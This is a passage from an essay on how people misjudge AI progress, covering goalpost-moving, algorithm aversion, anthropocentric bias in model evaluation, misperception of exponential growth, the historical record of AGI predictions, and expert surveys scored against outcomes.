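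*Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) applies a similar defence to OpenAI's o3, a language model that some people had taken for AGI. It defines intelligence as the ability to create new skills in unfamiliar conditions. Under this definition, having a skill is not enough to make a system intelligent, and the intelligence behind the skill may belong to the programmers.

But people can use this defence after every success, so a fair test is whether they stated their standard before the result. Those who said in advance that a task would prove little can keep saying so, but those who said it would prove a lot need evidence, other than the machine's success, that it lacks the wider ability. They should then name their next standard before a machine meets it. Hofstadter passes this test because Deep Blue plainly lacked the wider ability, and in 1996 he named music and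 literature "at an artistic level" as the achievements that would trouble him.

The blogger gus1365199 draws a similar distinction in *Summits and Goalposts*, using the ideas of the philosopher Imre Lakatos. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers proposed an unseen planet, calculated where to look, and found Neptune there. Defenders of an Earth-centred universe kept adding circles to their model, but these additions only explained past observations and predicted nothing new. A revised standard for AI is respectable if it can be put to a new test, as the proposed planet was.

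His example is ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle benchmarks that grew out of a 2019 paper by François Chollet, who defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. The best models at first scored about 5%, and OpenAI's o3 reached about 80% in late 2024. The organisers released a harder version in early 2025, and leading models took about a year to reach a nearly human level on it. A third version, made of interactive tasks, followed in March 2026, and GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on it that spring. Each version set a definite target that models could reach. But designers who look for tasks that current models fail will get low scores at first, whatever the models' general ability. How fast the scores then rise is better evidence of how far AI has to go.

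Marcus partly passes the test on the Riemann proof because of his 2024 prediction about verifiable methods. His comparison with Deep Blue is weaker, because Deep Blue could only play chess, while Claude also writes software and can discuss its own proofs. The argument that Claude is narrow therefore has to rely on the kinds of work in which nobody can check the answer.

### What people value after reading about AI

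Santoro and Monin (2023) tested for the AI effect in five studies with 5,111 people, reported in *The AI Effect*. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, about 800 people in the main study read an article on either the AI revolution or the remarkable attributes of trees, then rated how essential each of 20 traits was to being human. Those who had read about AI gave higher ratings to traits that people think machines lack, such as personality and morality.

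*Moving the Goal Posts* reports a similar shift in judgements of art. People who first evaluated an AI-made sculpture gave more weight to criteria that apply less well to AI when they then rated a human-made one. Discussions in Reddit's art forums and reviews on the website Artnet shifted the same way after ChatGPT's release, though other changes in the art world during those years may have contributed.

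Exposure to AI can also have the reverse effect. In *Large language models have divergent effects on self perceptions*, people saw the abilities to act and to feel as less uniquely human after reading answers written by language models. Reading news about AI may make people defend what is distinctive about humans, while reading AI's output may make it seem more like them, but the studies differ in too many other ways to be sure that this explains the opposite results.

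Label experiments come closer to measuring discounting, because the work stays the same and only its supposed author changes. Bellaiche and colleagues (2023), in *Humans versus AI*, showed people AI-made paintings and randomly labelled some of them as human work. People rated the paintings with the human label higher for liking, beauty, profundity and worth. In Porter and Machery's *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably* (2024), 696 participants rated poems on 14 qualities. Those who believed AI had written the poems rated them lower on 13 of the 14 than those who believed people had, regardless of the real author. Participants who were told nothing about authorship preferred the AI's poems.

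Some of this penalty is defensible, because the label tells readers about a poem's origin, and they may care whether anyone lived through the grief it describes. The ratings also aren't estimates of what AI can do, since a person can find a machine's poem worthless and still expect machines to write most software within a year.

### Abandoning a formula after seeing it err

Discounting what a machine achieves can cost people money. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, asked 361 people to act as a business school's admissions officer and predict how well past applicants had done, as a percentile among their classmates. For ten paid predictions, participants had to choose between their own judgement and a statistical model. Before choosing, some saw 15 of the model's predictions alongside the true results, some made 15 predictions of their own, some did both and some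 did neither.

The model's predictions were off by about 23 percentile points on average and people's by about 27, so betting on the model would have earned an average of $1.78 instead of $1.38. Yet people who had seen the model make predictions were less likely to bet on it, even when they had seen that it was more accurate than they were.

The pattern recurred when people ranked American states by number of airline passengers, where the model's errors were half as large as theirs. It also recurred when the alternative to the model was another participant's judgement. Across the five studies, 610 of the 741 people who saw both sets of predictions saw the model do better. Among these people, the drop in bets on the model was still statistically significant in three of the four studies that could measure it.

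It was reasonable to lose some confidence in the model, since the researchers had introduced it as the sophisticated work of thoughtful analysts and its typical error of 23 points was large. People who saw only the model's errors also couldn't know that their own would be larger. Those who saw both did know, yet in the first study they were about equally confident in the model (2.63 out of 5) and in themselves (2.66), and most still bet on themselves. They mistakenly judged the model against perfection when the alternative was a less accurate person.

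This result fits with people's high expectations of sham AI, which never visibly failed. Someone may expect too much of a system before using it and too little after its first mistake.

However, people are not generally averse to machines. MIT's *How we really judge AI* cites a well-known 2019 paper in which people preferred advice from algorithms. To reconcile this with the evidence of aversion, Lu and co-authors combined 163 studies with about 82,000 participants. Where people thought AI more capable than humans and saw no need for personal treatment, they favoured AI by 0.27 standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. Otherwise they favoured humans by 0.50. *Not all AI is created equal* (2025), an analysis of 440 results on consumers, found an average resistance of only 0.21 and concluded that it changes quickly and often depends on how researchers study it. People's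 rejection of the 2015 model is also uncertain evidence of how they treat a chatbot that can explain itself and correct mistakes, because that model was a fixed formula that could do neither.

### Slips in people, incapacity in machines

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, argue that researchers make a similar mistake with language models. When a model fails a test, they tend to conclude that it lacks the ability. Psychologists distinguish competence, which is what someone is able to do, from performance, which is what they do on one occasion. A nervous student, for example, may fail an exam on a subject they know. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes a related double standard, in which researchers expect near-perfect scores from models but overlook people's errors.

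Lakretz and colleagues found that people were better than language models at matching verbs to distant subjects in sentences with clauses nested inside other clauses. Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had received none. When Lampinen added a few examples to the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

A second case remains in dispute. Webb and colleagues found that language models could match people at letter puzzles such as "if ABC becomes ABD, what does MNO become?" When Lewis and Mitchell shuffled the alphabet, the models did worse. The two researchers took this as a sign that the models had no general grasp of analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in a list, which models did badly without a programming tool.

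Millière and Rathkopf also object to dismissing a method just because people do not use it. They argue that a model with a general procedure for addition would be competent even if no person adds that way, whereas one that had memorised a huge table of sums would not understand addition, because it would fail on sums outside the table. McDermott had earlier defended chess programs on much the same grounds.

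The best reply is that we have better grounds for excusing people's mistakes than machines'. Someone who slips on one sum has usually got thousands of others right, and we know from long experience which human abilities go together. Millière and Rathkopf themselves warn that such background knowledge may not carry over to language models, and without it a failure is harder to dismiss as a slip. Also, if every wrong answer could be due to the prompt, the format or too little computing time, no test could ever show that a model lacked an ability.

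The value of an excuse for a model's failure therefore depends on the test it suggests. If a model fails on the shuffled alphabet because it counts badly, a counting tool should restore its score. If the score stays low, Lewis and Mitchell's reading becomes more plausible. For a hospital or a bank that has to rely on the model as it is, though, the failure matters whatever its cause.

### Straight lines through doubling

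People can also judge today's machines correctly and still underestimate next year's. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, Wagenaar and Sagaria (1975) gave people rapidly growing series of numbers and asked them to continue the series by intuition. Their answers were far too low, and it was not unusual for two-thirds of the participants to give less than a tenth of the correct figure.

Suppose that the longest task an AI system can complete takes a person one hour, and that this length doubles every six months, to two, four and then eight hours. A straight-line forecast adds another four hours, the size of the last gain, every six months after that, while an exponential forecast continues the doubling.

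| Time from now | Straight line | Doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 12 hours | 16 hours |
| 1 year | 16 hours | 32 hours |
| 2 years | 24 hours | 128 hours |
| 4 years | 40 hours | 2,048 hours |

After six months the forecast is a quarter too low, which looks like an ordinary miss, but after four years it is too low by a factor of about 50. Regular updating does not remove the error, because a forecaster who redraws the line from the latest gain every six months will still be a quarter too low each time.

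The table assumes that the doubling continues, and often it does not. If progress levelled off at 30 hours, the straight-line forecast would be much closer after four years, and the exponential forecast would be far too high. So a forecaster needs reasons to think that growth will or won't continue, as well as correct arithmetic. Intuition about growth may have contributed to recent forecasts that underestimated AI progress, but many professional forecasters plot AI trends on logarithmic scales, where steady doubling appears as a straight line, so they don't have to rely on that intuition.

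### Lowering the bar

People also lower the standard for AGI. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically ...". Daniela Amodei used a lower standard when she suggested a kind of AGI based on coding alone, as did Bubeck and colleagues when they described GPT-4 as an early, incomplete AGI. Others can easily drop the qualifying words when they repeat these two claims.

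Money can depend on what counts as AGI. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* reports that Microsoft's special access to OpenAI's technology lasts until OpenAI declares that it has reached AGI. In October 2025 the two companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any such declaration. OpenAI, which has the most to gain from the declaration, no longer makes the final decision, but the experts will still have to decide what counts as AGI.

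Some people who say that intelligent machines have already arrived haven't lowered their standards. In the Turing test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges text messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Scientific American reports that GPT-4.5 decisively passed in 2025 and that the result barely made the news. Anyone who had long accepted Turing's standard could justifiably say it had been met, and anyone who had accepted it but dismissed the result should have explained why. People who claim or deny that AGI has arrived should be able to point to a definition that is older than the model they are discussing.

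### Both errors in one person

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats anthropomorphism as the opposite of anthropocentric bias, in which people overlook an ability because it does not look human. No published experiment appears to have measured both tendencies in the same people. Dietvorst and colleagues compared people who had seen a model err with a separate group who had not, and participants in the label experiments were never asked what they thought AI could do.

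A simple experiment could test whether the same people overreact to both successes and failures. Researchers would ask each participant to predict how well a model will do on tasks it usually passes and tasks it usually fails, show them one success and one failure, and score their revised predictions against the model's actual record. If the same people overreacted to both, believers and doubters would share a tendency to read too much into single vivid results. If different people made the two errors, the group's average prediction could look well calibrated even though almost no one's own predictions were.

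## The record of dated predictions since 1950

Dated predictions about intelligent machines let us check later whether people expected too much or too little. Researchers have published such predictions since 1950, and writers often quote the early ones to argue that experts always think AI is close. In *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, Muehlhauser (2016) traced many of these predictions to their original texts and found that the early optimism was real, but that people exaggerate some of its most famous examples.

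### What the early optimists predicted

Turing (1950) made two predictions in the paper that proposed his test. He thought that "in about fifty years' time" a computer with a storage capacity of about a billion binary digits could do well enough at the test that an average questioner would have at most a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. He also believed that by the end of the century "one will be able to speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted".

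Turing offered both as conjectures. His figure for memory was reasonable, since a billion binary digits is 125 megabytes, about what a home computer had in 2000. The programs took longer than he predicted. GPT-4.5 passed a Turing test in 2025, though a weaker program may have met Turing's modest standard before then. He was also too early about public opinion, judging by the arguments in the 1990s over whether Deep Blue could think.

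On 14 November 1957 Herbert Simon gave a banquet speech in Pittsburgh that he had written with Allen Newell, published as Simon and Newell (1958), *Heuristic Problem Solving*. He announced that the world already had machines "that think, that learn, and that create", and that they would handle the same range of problems as the human mind "in a visible future". He gave no date for that, but he made narrower predictions that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion and would write music that critics admired. The chess prediction took 40 years to come true. Simon said in an email, *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (1998), that these predictions had nothing to do with the Turing test, so it is a mistake to count the chess prediction as a failed date for AGI.

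Simon's most quoted prediction is that machines would "be capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". It comes from a 1960 essay, so the deadline was 1980, although the web page *Overly Optimistic AI Predictions* and many writers date it to 1965. In the same passage, Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in work on rough ground, in some kinds of problem-solving and in face-to-face services. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon was predicting anything like HLMI. Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, finds that the essay's predictions about how people and machines would divide work have held up remarkably well.

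This context makes Simon's prediction look only somewhat better. Comparative advantage depends on what each worker is *relatively* good at. A manager who types faster than her secretary may still leave the typing to him because her time is worth more elsewhere. Similarly, people could keep their jobs even if machines could do every job better. Simon clearly did not expect machines to take over all work by 1980, but he did say they would be able to do it by then, and they were not able to.

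Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, wrote in 1967 that within a generation "the problem of creating 'artificial intelligence' will be substantially solved". Darrach (1970) reported a more extreme prediction by Minsky in *Shaky, the first electronic person*, published in *Life* magazine on 20 November 1970. Minsky reportedly said that in three to eight years there would be "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being". The machine would be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics, and a few months later its powers would be "incalculable".

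Minsky denied saying this. He wrote a long rebuttal at the time, and in an interview published in 1997 he called the quotation "made up". There are good reasons to distrust the article, which gives Alan Turing's first name as Ronald and misspells the name of its main subject, the robot Shakey. It opens with Darrach watching Shakey push a block off a platform, but Bert Raphael, one of the robot's developers, said the team never gave Darrach a demonstration because they were changing computers at the time.

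Minsky's account of what he had believed is also uncertain. He recalled agreeing with John McCarthy, another founder of AI, that an intelligent system might take between four and four hundred years, but the earliest source Muehlhauser could find for Minsky's view dates from 1981. The 1967 sentence is more reliable evidence because Minsky published it himself. That prediction was still too optimistic, but its timescale was a generation instead of eight years.

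The mathematician I. J. Good publicly revised his predictions about intelligent machines. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or about 13 to 30 years. In 1962 he predicted that machines designing better machines would drive an explosive growth in science in 1978. In 1970 he expected a machine far more intelligent than any person in about 1994, give or take ten years. These dates were 20, 16 and 24 years away when he gave them.

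### Doubters and a poll from 1972

Prominent scientists disagreed with the optimists at the time. At a panel discussion in 1961, Minsky offered to bet that a computer would eventually read handwriting faster than people. John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, replied, "how long do we have to wait? Will I live so long?" In 1963 Claude Shannon wrote that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. But he warned that forecasts are usually far too conservative, because people project progress in a straight line while technology grows exponentially.

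Other predictions gave dates that were much too late. In 1997, after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, the astrophysicist and Go enthusiast Piet Hut told The New York Times, "It may be a hundred years before a computer beats humans at Go", and added that it might take even longer. DeepMind's program AlphaGo defeated Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in 2016, after less than a fifth of the time Hut suggested. Chess had taken four times as long as Simon predicted. Hut had some reason for doubt, since Deep Blue's method of searching through vast numbers of moves did not work well for Go. AlphaGo used neural networks to choose which moves to search.

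| Prediction | Made in | Expected by | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computer passes for human with 30% of questioners | 1950 | About 2000 | Achieved by 2025 |
| A computer is world chess champion | 1957 | 1967 | A computer beat the champion in 1997 |
| Machines can do any work a person can do | 1960 | 1980 | Not yet |
| Machines that improve themselves transform science | 1962 | 1978 | Not by then |
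| A computer beats the best people at Go | 1997 | About 2097 | Achieved in 2016 |

A 1972 poll is better evidence of what the field as a whole expected than any of these quotations. The British AI researcher Donald Michie published the results in 1973. The respondents were 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to machine intelligence. Of these, 27% expected computers with the intelligence of an adult human within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% in more than 50 years. Only two years before the poll, Darrach had reported that "give us 15 years" was a common remark among AI researchers.

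The median answer was 50 years, or 2022. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, notes that almost all later surveys had shorter medians, typically 30 to 40 years. The poll seems to have offered only five answers, so some people who thought 35 years likely may have chosen 50. AI Impacts, a project that studies AI forecasting, says in its summary *Michie Survey* that it is also unclear whether Michie ran the poll himself.

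These computer scientists were more cautious than Simon or Minsky, but more than half still chose a period that had ended by 2022 without such a machine. The 42% who answered "more than 50 years" were right, but they gave no latest date, so nobody could ever show that they were too optimistic.

### Ninety-five predictions, one date each

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, looked for patterns in a much larger collection of predictions. Researchers at the Singularity Institute, which studied the risks of advanced AI, had collected 257 predictions about AI made from 1950 onwards, 95 of which gave a timeline for human-level AI.

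Armstrong reduced each timeline to one year so he could compare them. If someone gave a range, he took the midpoint, and if they gave a year with a 50% chance, he took that year. He counted a survey as one prediction and used its median answer. If someone gave a date only for a weaker or stronger kind of AI, he used that date unchanged. He also had to decide what people meant by phrases such as "during this century".

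This made the predictions comparable but removed information. It dropped Good's margin of "give or take ten years" and gave a poll of dozens of scientists no more weight than one writer's guess.

The predicted dates were commonly 50 years apart, and seven were after 2100. The most common prediction was 16 to 25 years ahead, which accounted for 21 of the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala attributed to experts (34%) and 13 of the 33 they attributed to non-experts (39%).

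One cynical explanation is that such a date is close enough to make a researcher's work seem relevant but too distant to prove them wrong during their career. Muehlhauser (2015), in *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?*, suggests more charitably that people with no idea when a technology will arrive may pick something between 10 and 50 years, because anything sooner seems unlikely without a clear path to it, and anything later seems overconfident.

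A forecaster can reasonably keep postponing the date they predict for AGI. If AGI depends on a discovery that has the same 3.4% chance of happening each year, the median wait is 20 years, and it is still 20 years if the discovery has not happened a decade later. A forecaster who had always believed this would be right to keep saying "twenty years", though they should not be very confident in any particular date.

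Armstrong and Sotala also tested the idea that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy, 12 (22%) fell within five years of the expected death. About 18% would have done so by chance if the gaps between expected death and predicted AI had been spread evenly over 60 years, so the evidence does not support the idea.

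Armstrong and Sotala also compared the full set with 15 predictions that had already failed. The waiting times were similar, and they thought the newer predictions might well suffer from the same errors. But a correct prediction that AI is 20 years away has the same waiting time as a failed prediction of 20 years, so the similarity is weak evidence that the newer ones are wrong.

### The misread column

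Armstrong and Sotala concluded in the paper that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's. In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts explained that this result came from a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed.

The data did not record who was an expert. Eight columns recorded how people had reached their predictions, for example by model, philosophical argument or "expert authority". The last label apparently covered both experts who relied on their own intuition and non-experts who relied on experts' opinions. It applied to 62 predictions, the same number that the paper had attributed to experts.

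An AI researcher who gave reasons for a date could therefore end up among the non-experts. This happened to Marcus Hutter and Ben Goertzel, who both worked on AGI, while Darrach, the *Life* journalist, counted as an expert. Five people, including Good and Kurzweil, appeared in both groups, so they were partly being compared with themselves. Muehlhauser had already repeated the mistaken finding in his 2015 report, and he removed it in July 2016.

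Armstrong then sorted an edited version of the data by what people actually did.

| Group | Predicted AI 10 to 25 years ahead | Predicted AI more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

AGI researchers' predictions were closer to those of futurists than to those of other AI researchers, and people outside all three groups expected the longest wait. Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse". The percentages would fit groups of 13, 22, 15 and 8 predictions. If so, the 54% for AGI researchers represents only seven predictions.

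Once the misread column is corrected, the data no longer support the claim that experts and non-experts gave the same answers. The wide disagreement and the result about life expectancy still hold, because neither depended on that column. Armstrong still saw a preference for dates 10 to 25 years ahead in every group except "others", but it was much weaker among AI researchers than among AGI researchers and futurists.

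Grace's correction does not show that experts are good at predicting AI. Research on expertise finds that experts do best when they face similar problems repeatedly and quickly learn whether they were right. People who predict AGI have neither advantage. A later paper by Armstrong, Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, still rated expert judgement about AI timelines as poor. Armstrong and Sotala's argument about feedback supports that view and does not depend on the spreadsheet.

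### Who publishes a date

AGI researchers may expect AGI soon because they know more about it, or because people who already expected it soon were more likely to join the field. Someone who thinks AGI is centuries away has little reason to spend a career on it. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) guesses that choosing forecasters from optimistic groups like this one makes the median predicted date about two decades earlier.

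People with early dates are probably also more likely to publish them, since "AI within 20 years" makes a better article than "not for a long time". Suppose 100 researchers hold the views found in the 1972 poll, so that 27 expect human-level AI within 20 years and 73 do not. If half of the first group publish a date but only a tenth of the second group do, about two-thirds of the published dates will be within 20 years, even though only 27 of the 100 researchers expect AI that soon. AI Impacts puts the effect of this bias at less than ten years, though this is also a guess.

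Another weakness of the collection that Armstrong and Sotala used is that many of its forecasters knew each other or came from the same source. Muehlhauser examined 65 individual forecasts from a later version of the collection. Five came from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close-knit group of futurists who met in the 1990s, and 23 from interviews that one man, Alexander Kruel, conducted in 2011 and 2012. Together, these make up about 70% of the total. The people who searched for forecasts worked for an institute co-founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who belonged to the group of futurists. They might have found different predictions if they had known other people.

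The collection also contains only three individual predictions published between 1971 and 1992, all of which extrapolated computing power to the level of the human brain. Companies spent heavily on AI in the 1980s, but Muehlhauser concludes that the excitement was mainly about "expert systems", programs that applied specialists' rules to narrow problems. The common complaint that experts have promised human-level AI in every decade since the 1950s therefore has little support for about twenty of those years.

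Lists of famous mistakes are even more selective. *Overly Optimistic AI Predictions* gathers only predictions that proved too early, so it cannot show how often predictions are too early. It would leave out Hut's remark about Go and Muehlhauser's confident, correct prediction in 2015 that there would be no HLMI within ten years.

Readers of such lists also know how things turned out, and may wrongly think that people at the time should have known too. *AI prediction case study 1* warns about this in its discussion of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where AI research got its name. Muehlhauser tried to imagine what he would have believed in the 1960s. He thought he might have believed the optimists if he had studied the field for less than 15 hours and talked mostly to them, but after more than 40 hours he would probably have sided with Shannon and Pierce.

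### How much the early misses count

Even if every past prediction had failed, that would not show that the next one is wrong. Suppose that someone has announced every January since 1960 that AGI will arrive within 20 years, and that it arrives at the end of 2035. The 56 announcements from 1960 to 2015 are wrong, and the 20 from 2016 to 2035 are right. But on the day before AGI arrives, only the 56 wrong announcements have passed their deadlines, so a critic could truthfully say that none of the forecaster's predictions had come true yet.

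The years without AGI are still evidence. One simple way to estimate a base rate, meaning how often something happens in general, is Laplace's rule of succession. It assumes that an event has the same unknown chance of happening every year, and that at the start every possible value of that chance was equally likely. After *n* years without the event:

chance of the event in the next *m* years = *m* ÷ (*n* + *m* + 1)

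Counting from the Dartmouth conference, this gives a 65% chance in 1966 that AGI would arrive within 20 years (20 ÷ 31). By 2026, after 70 years without AGI, the chance falls to 22% (20 ÷ 91). The long wait is a reason to be more doubtful than people were in the 1960s, but not to treat AGI as practically impossible in the near future.

The Riemann hypothesis shows the limits of this method. In 2012 Armstrong and Sotala used it as an example of a problem whose solution is hard to date, and remarked that its age suggested a proof was probably not close. The hypothesis had gone unproved for 153 years, so by Laplace's rule the chance of a proof within the next 14 years was about 8%. In November 2026, within that period, Alpöge released the proof he had worked out with Claude. An 8% chance is not negligible, so the proof doesn't show that the estimate was unreasonable in 2012. But someone who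 still relied on the problem's age in October 2026, after AI had solved many other open problems, would have been ignoring much better evidence.

The rule treats a year of research in 1975 and a year in 2026 as equal chances to build AGI, although far more effort now goes into AI. In his 2015 report, Muehlhauser cites the AI scientist Stuart Russell's view that industry had probably invested more in AI in the previous five years than governments had since the field began. Faster research could make the base rate too low, but it could also use up the easier discoveries and leave harder ones.

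Turing warned against this kind of generalisation in 1950. People had seen thousands of machines, each useful for only one narrow purpose, and concluded that all machines must be like that. He compared them to English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French.

Past failures count most heavily against new predictions that rest on the same reasoning. In the 1950s and 1960s, Simon and others generalised from a few programs that worked on small, well-defined problems, so a forecaster who does the same today deserves similar doubt. The failures of the 1960s are much weaker evidence against a forecast based on measurements of how quickly AI systems are improving at a wide range of tasks. The accuracy of earlier forecasts based on such measurements is a more useful guide.

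## Surveys and forecasts checked against what happened

Surveys put the same questions to everyone, including people who would never have published a predicted date, so they avoid some of the selection bias in the older record. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports an October 2023 survey by AI Impacts of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. Nobody can yet check the dates these researchers gave for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), but other surveys and forecasting tournaments asked about events due by 2025 or 2026, and many of those forecasts can now be checked.

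### How wording changes the answer

This is the survey behind the 69-year gap described earlier, between the median dates for machines doing every *task* (2047) and every *occupation* (2116).

The two questions differed in other ways too. The occupations question came after questions about particular jobs, and only the tasks question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some respondents may also have misread the occupations question. Sarma and colleagues describe full automation as requiring "economic deployment", but the survey told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption". Still, these differences seem too small to add up to 69 years.

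Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, describes a second effect that does not depend on the definition. Half of the respondents gave the number of years until the chance of a milestone would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave the chance that it would happen within a set number of years. The table shows the median answers.

| Question | Every task | Every occupation |
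|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (tasks) or 50 years (occupations) | 50% | 10% |

When the survey asked when machines would have an even chance of doing every task, the median answer was 20 years. When it asked for the chance within 20 years, the median answer was 30%. The median reached 50% only at 40 years, so asking for a probability instead of a date moved the forecast 20 years later.

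Different people answered the two forms, so nobody contradicted themselves. But if most researchers had a settled estimate, two large groups of them should have given similar answers. Many probably worked out an answer on the spot from whatever the question brought to mind, which may have been writing and programming for "every task" and surgeons and plumbers for "every occupation". Adamczewski notes that a purist might call the experts' opinion "undefined or unstable".

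The answers still carry some information. AI Impacts asked nearly the same questions in 2022 and 2023, so wording can't explain why the median date for tasks moved 13 years earlier and the date for occupations moved from 2164 to 2116. Part of the change may reflect who answered, since the 2023 survey drew on six publication venues instead of two, but ChatGPT had also come out between the surveys.

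Adamczewski combined the answers to the two questions and found a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. Individual researchers disagreed widely. A quarter put the chance by 2048 below 1%, and another quarter put it above 60%.

Adamczewski looked at 20 works that cited the survey and found seven that reported either date. Six gave only the earlier date, the one for tasks, and one gave both. Seven is a small sample, but anyone who learned of the survey from these works would probably think that AI researchers expected full automation around 2047.

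### Where estimates stand in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which collects forecasts every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the institute recruited 339 experts, including computer scientists, economists and people who work in the AI industry. Members of the public answer the same questions, as do superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments.

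The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's forecasts of when AGI would arrive, made between 20 April and 11 May 2026. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks. The system could cost at most five times as much to run as the human labour.

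The median expert gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming they would agree by then, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

If AGI has an 80% chance of arriving this century, and a 50% chance of arriving by 2050 if it does, then its overall chance of arriving by 2050 is only 40% (0.8 × 0.5). The same calculation gives 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065, so the overall chance passes 50% in the late 2050s. These figures are rough because they multiply the medians of two separate answers, but a headline saying that experts expect AGI by 2050 would leave out the 20% chance that it does not arrive by 2100.

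LEAP's definition leaves out physical work, so it should be easier to meet than HLMI. Yet LEAP's experts gave a later date for it than the researchers AI Impacts surveyed two and a half years earlier gave for HLMI. LEAP's panel includes economists, who may expect slower progress, but the mismatch is another reason not to treat any of these dates as precise.

An earlier LEAP question described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and asked what percentage of panellists would eventually choose each description as the best match. The institute first reported the average answer for rapid progress, 23%, as the probability of rapid progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel”* pointed out that these are different quantities. A forecaster who is certain that 30% of panellists will choose "slow" should answer 30%, and so should one who is only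 fairly confident of it. Similarly, a prediction that a candidate will get 55% of the vote does not mean a 55% chance of winning. The institute corrected its report.

The AGI question avoids this mistake because it asks for the probability that a majority will agree. But the result will still depend on what panellists count as AGI at the time, and the AI effect could lead them to raise their standards after machines meet the current ones.

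The newest forecasts give much earlier dates. On 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. By "superhuman AI researcher" they mean AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than stop using it. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. They belong to the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very rapid progress. Their main new evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past.

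These authors' forecasts therefore differ from those of the LEAP experts by decades, for roughly comparable kinds of AI. The LEAP panel answered in the spring, before the autumn's mathematical results, but six months of news probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that others have moved their dates closer since METR's estimate, and that many sceptics remain.

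### Scoring a probability

A single result rarely proves a probability wrong, since something with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten. Forecasting researchers therefore score many forecasts together. A common measure is the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, someone who always says 50% scores 0.25, and someone who is always certain and always wrong scores 1.

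Forecasters get the best (lowest) expected score by reporting what they believe. Suppose someone thinks an event has a 10% chance. If they report 10%, their expected score is 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1², or 0.09. Rounding down to 0% raises it to 0.10, and choosing 50% to be safe raises it to 0.25.

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held between June and October 2022, 169 superforecasters and specialists forecast threats to humanity and related developments, including progress in AI. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts with the results. Three of the AI questions were about scores on the benchmarks MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts), and the fourth was about a gold medal at the International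 Mathematical Olympiad.

The table shows the probabilities each group gave to what happened. The Brier scores are a simplified illustration, calculated by treating each result as a yes-or-no event and each group as one forecaster.

| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Brier score | Domain experts' probability | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 0.82 | 21.4% | 0.62 |
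| MMLU score | 7.2% | 0.86 | 25.0% | 0.56 |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 0.64 | 43.5% | 0.32 |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 0.95 | 8.6% | 0.84 |
| Average | 9.7% | 0.82 | 24.6% | 0.58 |

Both groups expected much slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. The four misses are weaker evidence of poor forecasting than four independent misses would be, because all four results depended on how fast language models improved. A forecaster who misjudged that would miss on all four.

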